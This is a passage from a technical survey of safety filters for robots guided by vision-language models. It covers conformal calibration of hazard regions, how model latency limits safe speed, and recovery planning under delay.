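The robot is still moving at 0.1 m/s when it reaches the edge, and it stops 11 cm inside. A larger p shortens the intrusion, but no finite p prevents it. The invariance proof requires the permitted rate of decrease to reach zero at the boundary, but the slack keeps it above zero. A large enough penalty on s instead of s² would keep this robot out but would not resolve the conflict in the corridor.

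Kim calls controllers that can trade safety against other goals "safety-informed" rather than safe. Once someone has ranked the harms, a designer can limit the loss of guarantees by softening only the less serious constraint. If the cables matter more, the robot steers right, crosses the wet patch and keeps its guarantee for the cables.

### Enlarging a region by its likely error

Santos and colleagues suggest calibrating the VLM's output as future work, and conformal prediction is a common way to do it. In each of 99 calibration scenes, people mark the true hazard, and an engineer measures how far it extends beyond the region that the system inferred. For 90% coverage, the engineer takes the 90th smallest of these errors. If it is 12 cm, the system enlarges every inferred region by 12 cm:

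g_new(x) = g(x) − 0.12

If a new scene comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1st (smallest) to 100th. The enlarged region covers the hazard if the new error is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. For n scenes in place of 99 and an accepted miss rate δ, the rank to use is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

The inferred set then contains the labelled hazards in at least 90% of new scenes. Calibration doesn't correct a wrong friction bound or a late update. The 90% is also an average over all scenes, so if four fifths of them are offices with perfect coverage, coverage in the remaining kitchens could be only 50%. Coverage also depends on which 99 scenes the engineer collected. Across different calibration sets of that size, true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

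If the system misses a hazard completely, there is no region to enlarge, so the error is infinite. Once 10 of the 99 scenes contain such a miss, the 90th smallest error is infinite too, and the filter has to forbid the whole floor. The best model in Tabbara and colleagues' test missed 44% of failures, which is far too many for a margin to correct. If nobody labelled wet floors as hazards, the measured error for a wet floor is zero, and calibration does not reveal the omission.

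The chance of at least one error also grows along a trajectory. If each of 20 images has an independent 90% chance of correct coverage, all 20 are correct only 12% of the time. An engineer can instead calibrate on whole trajectories, using the largest error in each one. This covers the full trajectory, but it requires 99 recorded trajectories and usually gives a wider margin.

### Calibrated semantic constraints in 2025 and 2026

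*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the labels on a map but not the outlines of regions. In its outdoor simulation, the robot must stay 4 m from people but only 0.5 m from trees. For each map cell, the system keeps every label whose estimated probability exceeds a calibrated cut-off, and the planner uses the kept label that requires the most distance. When trees partly hid a person, the most likely label was "tree", but the system also kept "person", so the robot kept its distance.

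The researchers set the cut-off from 50 calibration environments, using the largest error over all cells and times on ten sample paths. With a 90% target, every label set along the route contained the true label in 90.16% of 61 test environments, and 96.72% of missions succeeded. A planner that used only the most likely label succeeded in 65.57% of missions, though its average path was shorter, at 49 m instead of 72 m. When the researchers changed the number and position of the trees and simulated dusk and dawn, coverage fell to 80.33%. The guarantee also doesn't apply to objects the sensor never registers, because an unmeasured cell counts as free space.

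This method needs a fixed list of labels. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the list grow. An image-text model represents each map cell and each label as a vector, and the system keeps every label whose vector is within a threshold distance of the cell's. Adding a label doesn't change the cell's distances to the other labels, so the threshold stays usable. A slower, more accurate model later supplies correct labels, which the system uses to adjust the threshold.

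After each check, the system changes its accepted risk by

0.05 × (0.1 − error)

where the error is 1 if any nearby label set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the accepted risk by 0.045, which widens the label sets, and a success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes balance one miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10%.

This guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If the accepted risk starts at 0.1, the published bound allows the average miss rate to differ from 10% by up to 19/T after T steps, so it could still be as high as 29% after 100 steps. The misses may also come in a burst, such as just after the robot enters a new room. The guarantee begins only once the true label is on the list. If no known label is close enough to a cell, the system adds no semantic margin there.

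In 2,195 simulated episodes, the share that ended in a semantic violation was 25.5% for a method with no semantic rules, 13.1% when the robot used the most likely label, and 9.8% with CoSMO. The success rate fell from 18.4% with the most likely label to 13.8% with CoSMO. Label coverage is also different from trip safety. On a real four-legged robot, the label sets contained the true label 90.73% of the time, yet 5 of 30 trials ended in a semantic violation.

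Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, calibrate predictions of where objects will move. For example, a VLM estimates when a loose ceiling fixture will fall. Their score is the largest position error over a trajectory. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and a 95% target, they use the 951st smallest score. The guarantee covers only objects on a list made in advance.

Kim and colleagues treat the robot's ability to respond as a separate problem. While the robot runs, their filter accepts a new prediction only if the robot could still brake to safety under it. A hazard discovered late can still cause harm, because after rejecting a prediction the filter has to rely on an older one or make an emergency stop with no guarantee of safety.

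In simulation, 149 of 150 episodes were safe, compared with 43.3% for a filter that used only the objects' current positions. Removing the conformal margin lowered the number of safe episodes only to 148, so nearly all of the measured benefit came from predicting the fall. Calibration was still needed for the formal coverage guarantee.

Calibration can also limit false alarms when a safety filter needs a bound on missed hazards. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha et al., 2025) uses a model to list possible dangers, such as "near human", and flags any scene description that is unusually close to one. It sets the threshold using only descriptions of safe scenes, so it doesn't bound the rate of missed hazards. In data from a real four-legged robot, the method caught between 51% and 82% of hazards, depending on the model that compared the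 descriptions.

### Proved, assumed and measured

The table applies these distinctions to the systems from earlier sections. A theorem about an exact value function does not count as a proof for a learned one.

| System | Proved | Main assumptions | Only measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | Robot avoids the inferred failure set | Disturbance bound holds; robot is outside the tube when each update finishes | Match between the region and what the person meant |
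| Brunke and colleagues | Gripper position stays out of the listed regions | Program has a solution; arm follows commands; objects stay still | Whether the list and map are right; tilting of the cup |
| Feng and colleagues | No guarantee of continued safety | – | 3 semantic violations in 110 runs |
| CORE (Ravichandran and colleagues) | Bound on the risk of entering an undetected hazard | Correct detection rates; a condition over time that the proof does not fully establish | 28 of 30 violations prevented in simulation, 13 of 15 on the robot |
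| AlphaAdj | h stays positive whatever the VLM's score | Obstacles stay still; a permitted action always exists | Extra clearance around people |
| Safe-SAGE | A wrong label cannot remove the barrier | Fixed heading; robot sets its velocity directly | Behaviour while turning |
| AEGIS | Estimated distance to one obstacle stays positive | Right obstacle; ellipsoids enclose it and the gripper | 77.9% of episodes without a collision (position only) |
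| KNOWS | No certificate against collisions | – | Collisions in 27.4% of episodes with still obstacles |
| CSF | Filtered motion satisfies the active rules if the proposed motion does | One filter call, on an estimate of the motion | 80 to 90% less dangerous motion |
| Latent reachability filter | No guarantee for the learned values | – | Spills fell from 11 to 4 in 15 runs |
| LatentCBF | Bound on how steep the value function is | Small differences between states grow slowly | No spills; 80% of lifts succeeded |
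| Saxena and colleagues | No guarantee for the learned policy | – | 80.8% success with two fragile objects |
| AnySafe | A new matching image counts as a failure at least 90% of the time | New pairs resemble the calibration pairs | 8.2% of unsafe states classified as safe |
| Tabbara and colleagues | No guarantee for the learned values | – | In Safe Grab, arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and an unnamed one in 74% |

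## How delay limits speed and protection

A reachability filter's guarantee holds only if the robot is outside the new tube after every update. The robot keeps moving while the system computes each update, so even when the new constraint is correct, the robot can already be inside the tube by the time it arrives.

### Four delays and the distance they use up

Four delays separate a camera image from a corrected action:

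- **Model response:** the language model or detector returns its answer.
- **Grounding:** the system finds the named region and places it on the map.
- **Filter recomputation:** the filter updates its value function or barrier function.
- **Control step:** the filter computes the next action.

The source of the largest delay differs between systems. In CORE, the model accounts for 4.37 seconds of the roughly 5.2-second delay. In Santos and colleagues' system, the tube update took 3 seconds, and computing each action took a further 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average in simulation. AlphaAdj's model only adjusts α, so the system has nothing to ground or recompute.

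If the four delays add up to T, a robot moving at speed v travels vT before it starts to brake. With braking a, it then needs another v²/2a to stop. It can therefore stop before a stationary hazard only if the system can recognise the hazard from a distance D that satisfies

D ≥ vT + v²/2a

At 1 m/s with braking of 1 m/s², this distance is T + 0.5 metres. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed for a given D:

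v = √(a²T² + 2aD) − aT

The table uses three reported model response times as T, with braking of 1 m/s².

| Model | Delay | Distance needed at 1 m/s | Highest speed if D is 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in AlphaAdj | 0.158 s | 0.66 m | 2.7 m/s |
| Gemma 3 27B, in CORE | 4.1 s | 4.6 m | 0.88 m/s |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, tested for CORE | 26.6 s | 27.1 m | 0.15 m/s |

These distances and speeds are illustrative, not measured, and they leave out the other three delays. With CORE's full 5.2-second delay, the speed limit at 4 m falls to about 0.72 m/s. Stronger braking helps little when the delay is long. Doubling the deceleration raises the limit from 0.88 to 0.92 m/s for the 4.1-second delay, but from 2.7 to 3.7 m/s for the 0.158-second delay.

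The formula also assumes that the camera takes an image as soon as the hazard comes into range. If the system waits for each answer before it sends the next image, a hazard that appears just after one image may not be captured for almost 4.1 seconds. The total delay is then about 8.2 seconds, and the speed limit at 4 m drops to 0.47 m/s. Overlapping the queries shortens this delay but takes more computing power.

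This wait matters for CORE, which discards points less than 3 m away. At 0.35 m/s, the speed used for its certificate, the robot travels only 1.8 m during the full delay, so one correct answer about a hazard 3 m away arrives in time. But suppose the robot turns a corner and a wet-floor sign appears 4 m ahead, just after the camera has taken an image. If the next image comes 4.37 seconds later, the sign will be 2.5 m away, too close for CORE to add it to the map.

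Delays also vary, so a designer should plan for a slow answer rather than an average one. Ravichandran and colleagues report that grounding takes 0.75 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 seconds, and that the time varies because some scenes need more regions than others.

Moving hazards require even more distance. If a person and the robot move towards each other at 1 m/s each, the gap shrinks by 8.2 m in the 4.1 seconds between the camera image and the model's answer. The answer is also based on where the person was in the image, about 4 m from where they are when it arrives.

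### Waiting for the model or driving on

In a synchronous design, the controller waits for the model before choosing its next action. Chen and Chandra list three earlier navigation systems of this kind, with delays from 1.75 to 9.07 seconds. A robot that keeps following its last command during such a delay cannot react to anything, even a wall.

Stopping during each query avoids this problem but slows the robot down. Ravichandran and colleagues note that applying CORE's theorem directly would produce "stop-start" motion, so they use the theorem to set a maximum speed instead. For example, suppose a robot stops for 4.1 seconds, learns that the next 4 m are clear, and drives that distance in 4 seconds, accelerating and braking at 1 m/s². Its average speed is 0.49 m/s, about the same as the 0.47 m/s limit for a robot that drives continuously and sends one query at a time.

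An asynchronous design runs the model alongside the control loop. The filter keeps checking actions against the latest constraints, so the robot can still brake for a wall or stay out of a region already covered by those constraints. A filter with AlphaAdj's 0.0167-second control step completes about 245 steps in 4.1 seconds.

Those steps can't use an answer until it arrives. A robot moving at 1 m/s that photographs a wet-floor sign 4 m ahead is 10 cm past the sign when the answer arrives 4.1 seconds later. Until then, a faster control loop would only check the old constraints more often.

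An asynchronous system also needs a rule for how long to use an old answer. A wet-floor sign usually stays in place, so its region can remain on the map, but a person may have left. AlphaAdj discards any score more than 1.8 seconds old, whatever it describes.

*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) uses a fast planner to propose several paths and a VLM's delayed answer, which takes 1 to 2 seconds, to help choose between them. Combining the planner's and the VLM's preferences kept a real robot moving and reduced human interventions, compared with using the planner alone or waiting for the VLM. But the VLM cannot help if every proposed path crosses a hazard. The simulator also assumed that the VLM's answers were late but error-free, and it did not reproduce how real scenes change during the delay.

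Delay can also do more harm in unfamiliar conditions. In 4,000 paired simulated episodes, *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) found that a delay was nearly harmless when the camera kept its training viewpoint, but became a major source of unsafe behaviour when the viewpoint changed. The test covered only one policy and one set of tasks, but it suggests that engineers should also measure tolerance to delay outside the training conditions.

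### Keeping recovery options open

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) account for the language model's delay in the robot's plan. Their system, AESOP, uses a fast detector to detect unusual scenes and a slower language model to select a response. While the language model is running, the planner keeps the robot able to reach several safe places.

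The detector turns a description of the scene into a vector and compares it with vectors from the robot's ordinary past operation. If even the closest match is too different, the detector raises an alarm. The language model then either lets the robot continue or picks a recovery region, a place where the robot can safely remain, such as a spare landing pad.

At each step, the planner computes a nominal path for the task and a recovery path to each available region. If K is the longest expected reasoning time and T is now the length of the plan, both in time steps, the planner solves

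minimise the cost of the nominal path

subject to:

- every path follows the dynamics and the known constraints
- each recovery path ends in its own recovery region within the planned time
- all paths start with the same action
- all recovery paths share their first K actions

All paths start with the same action, so the robot still has a way to recover after taking a step along the nominal path. The K shared actions let it wait for the language model's output before choosing a region.

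Suppose a robot that cannot reverse is driving at 1 m/s when the detector raises an alarm. It could turn into a side bay 2.5 m ahead or stop farther along the corridor. The model may take 4.3 seconds to answer, and if the robot keeps its speed, it could pass the bay before then. To keep both options open for that long, the robot must average no more than 0.58 m/s.

After an alarm, the planner keeps the same set of regions and reduces K and T at each step. Sinha and colleagues prove that if a plan exists at the start and the model answers within K steps, the robot always satisfies the known constraints. If the model picks a region, the robot is inside it from T + 1 steps after the alarm onward.

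### What the drone tests showed

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random time and gave the model up to 1.5 seconds to respond. The table gives the share of flights that reached the region the model chose.

| Planner | Reached the chosen region |
|---|---|
| Planned a recovery only after the model answered | 15% |
| Kept recovery paths but ignored the reasoning time | 23% |
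| AESOP | 100% |

The 100% follows largely from the design, since the simulation stayed within the assumed time limit. The 23% is more informative because that planner always had some recovery path. In one example, grassy landing areas were within reach when the system queried the model. By the time the model chose one, the drone had flown on and could reach only other regions.

Sinha and colleagues timed 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo for flights with a real drone. The mean response time was 3.1 seconds, and they set K to the 95th percentile, 4.3 seconds. When another drone occupied the landing box, the drone diverted to a second box, and when both were occupied, it went to a holding zone. It slowed down when it encountered an unfamiliar but harmless keyboard, until the model's response allowed it to continue. The researchers do not report a success rate for these flights.

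### When the recovery guarantee fails

If K is set to the 95th percentile of the delay, about one answer in twenty arrives late. If the delays are independent, the chance of at least one late answer in 20 alarms is 64%. None came late in the real flights, and Sinha and colleagues leave the choice of a default recovery for late answers to future work. A larger K would make late answers rarer, but the robot would have to slow down more to keep its recovery options reachable. GPT-4 averaged 18.9 seconds when it wrote out its reasoning, longer than the drone's 10-second plan.

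The guarantee starts when the detector raises an alarm, so it does not cover hazards the detector misses. In a driving simulation with correct object labels supplied, a detector using the small model MPNet caught 69% of anomalies, while one using the larger model Mistral caught 95%. However, Mistral took 0.32 seconds per scene on the drone's computer, compared with 0.028 seconds for MPNet.

The alarm also does not identify where the hazard is. The shared actions avoid known obstacles but may carry the robot into the hazard that the language model is still assessing. A wheeled robot could reduce this risk by stopping immediately, whereas AESOP may let the robot keep making progress as long as its recovery regions remain within reach.

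During normal operation, the theorem guarantees only that at least one region is reachable, and that region may be the wrong one for the hazard. The language model can also make the wrong choice. In tests on text descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning and called for a recovery in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

The proof also assumes an exact dynamics model. The model used for the real drone left out the extra lift near a surface. This omission and a gap in position tracking made the drone jump upwards before it landed on the second box.

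### Preparing answers and buying time

Ganai and colleagues do the slow reasoning before an alarm. During normal flight, their system FORTRESS queries one model for possible landing places (5.8 seconds) and another for the list of dangers mentioned earlier (3.7 to 15.7 seconds), then stores the answers. After an alarm, checking a scene against the list takes 0.011 seconds and planning a path takes 1.28 seconds.

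FORTRESS also avoids dangerous regions on the way to safety, whereas AESOP's recovery paths account only for constraints that are already known. In simulated drone flights, FORTRESS produced successful and safe plans more often than versions of AESOP and of Santos and colleagues' system. However, the stored list must include the danger that occurs, and FORTRESS assumes that dangerous regions stay still and have a fixed radius.

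*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts the same sequence of fast alarm and slow reasoning to boats. After an alarm, a VLM chooses one of several short paths that stay on open water, or has the boat hold its position. A human operator can take over at any time. The paper cites an experiment on inland vessels suggesting that takeovers can take more than 20 seconds even in simple situations, so a model that answers in 10 seconds can still be useful.

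On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds retained most of the scene understanding of slower models. The system also kept the boat farther from fires than methods that used only geometry. Christensen and colleagues tested the full sequence from alarm to human takeover on the water, but with only one vessel, so the test does not show whether one operator could supervise several.

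The robot arm in *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) spends about 10 seconds writing a plan and then produces actions 10 times a second. Reasoning in advance works on a still tabletop, but the plan can fail if the scene changes afterward.

### What each remedy costs

The table applies the delay formula to four ways of handling a slow model, again assuming that the system can recognise the hazard from 4 m and that the robot brakes at 1 m/s². The first three rows use CORE's model tests.

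| Remedy | Delay | Highest speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and keep Gemma 3 27B | 4.1 s | 0.88 m/s | Longer trips |
| Use the smaller Gemma 3 12B | 2.2 s | 1.4 m/s | Correct unsafe regions fall from 85% to 67% |
| Leave out the written justification | 2.8 s | 1.2 m/s | Correct safe regions fall from 91% to 61% |
| Brake on a fast alarm while the model reasons | 0.1 s | 2.7 m/s | False alarms; no protection if the detector misses the hazard |

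Slowing down is the only one of these options that leaves the model's accuracy unchanged and needs no extra detector. It also gives the system more chances to look at a hazard before reaching it. But a 100 m trip takes 114 seconds at 0.88 m/s, compared with 72 seconds at the smaller model's limit. A slow robot can also still be in the way of a moving person.

A smaller model saves time on every query, but the speed helps little if the model misses the hazard. Gemma 3 12B missed about twice as many unsafe regions as the 27B model.

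Shorter outputs take less time to generate. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), a model that rewrites instructions for a robot policy slowed replanning to 3.6 times a second, and most of the added delay came from generating text. AlphaAdj avoids most of this delay by outputting a single score, but a single score cannot specify a new region to avoid. Leaving out the reasoning can also make a decision less safe. In Sinha and colleagues' air-taxi test, GPT-4 called for a recovery in 65% of dangerous anomalies when it answered with a single token, compared with 89% when it reasoned first.

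*SafeInferCom* (2026) checks a model's plan as the model writes it and intervenes when it finds an error. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this raised planning success from 54.8% to 78.2% without increasing the average time per answer. But the slowest 5% of answers took longer because some plans needed repeated corrections, so a system like AESOP would need a larger K.

Reserved recovery options let the robot move quickly until an alarm, but the designer must identify safe places in advance. The 2.7 m/s in the table also holds only if stopping is safe and the detector flags the hazard from 4 m away. In Sinha and colleagues' text-based tests, the threshold raised false alarms on about 5% of ordinary scenes. At ten checks a second, that would average one false alarm every two seconds, although similar scenes would tend to produce them in clusters. A robot that slowed down for up to 4.3 seconds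 after each cluster could lose much of its speed advantage.
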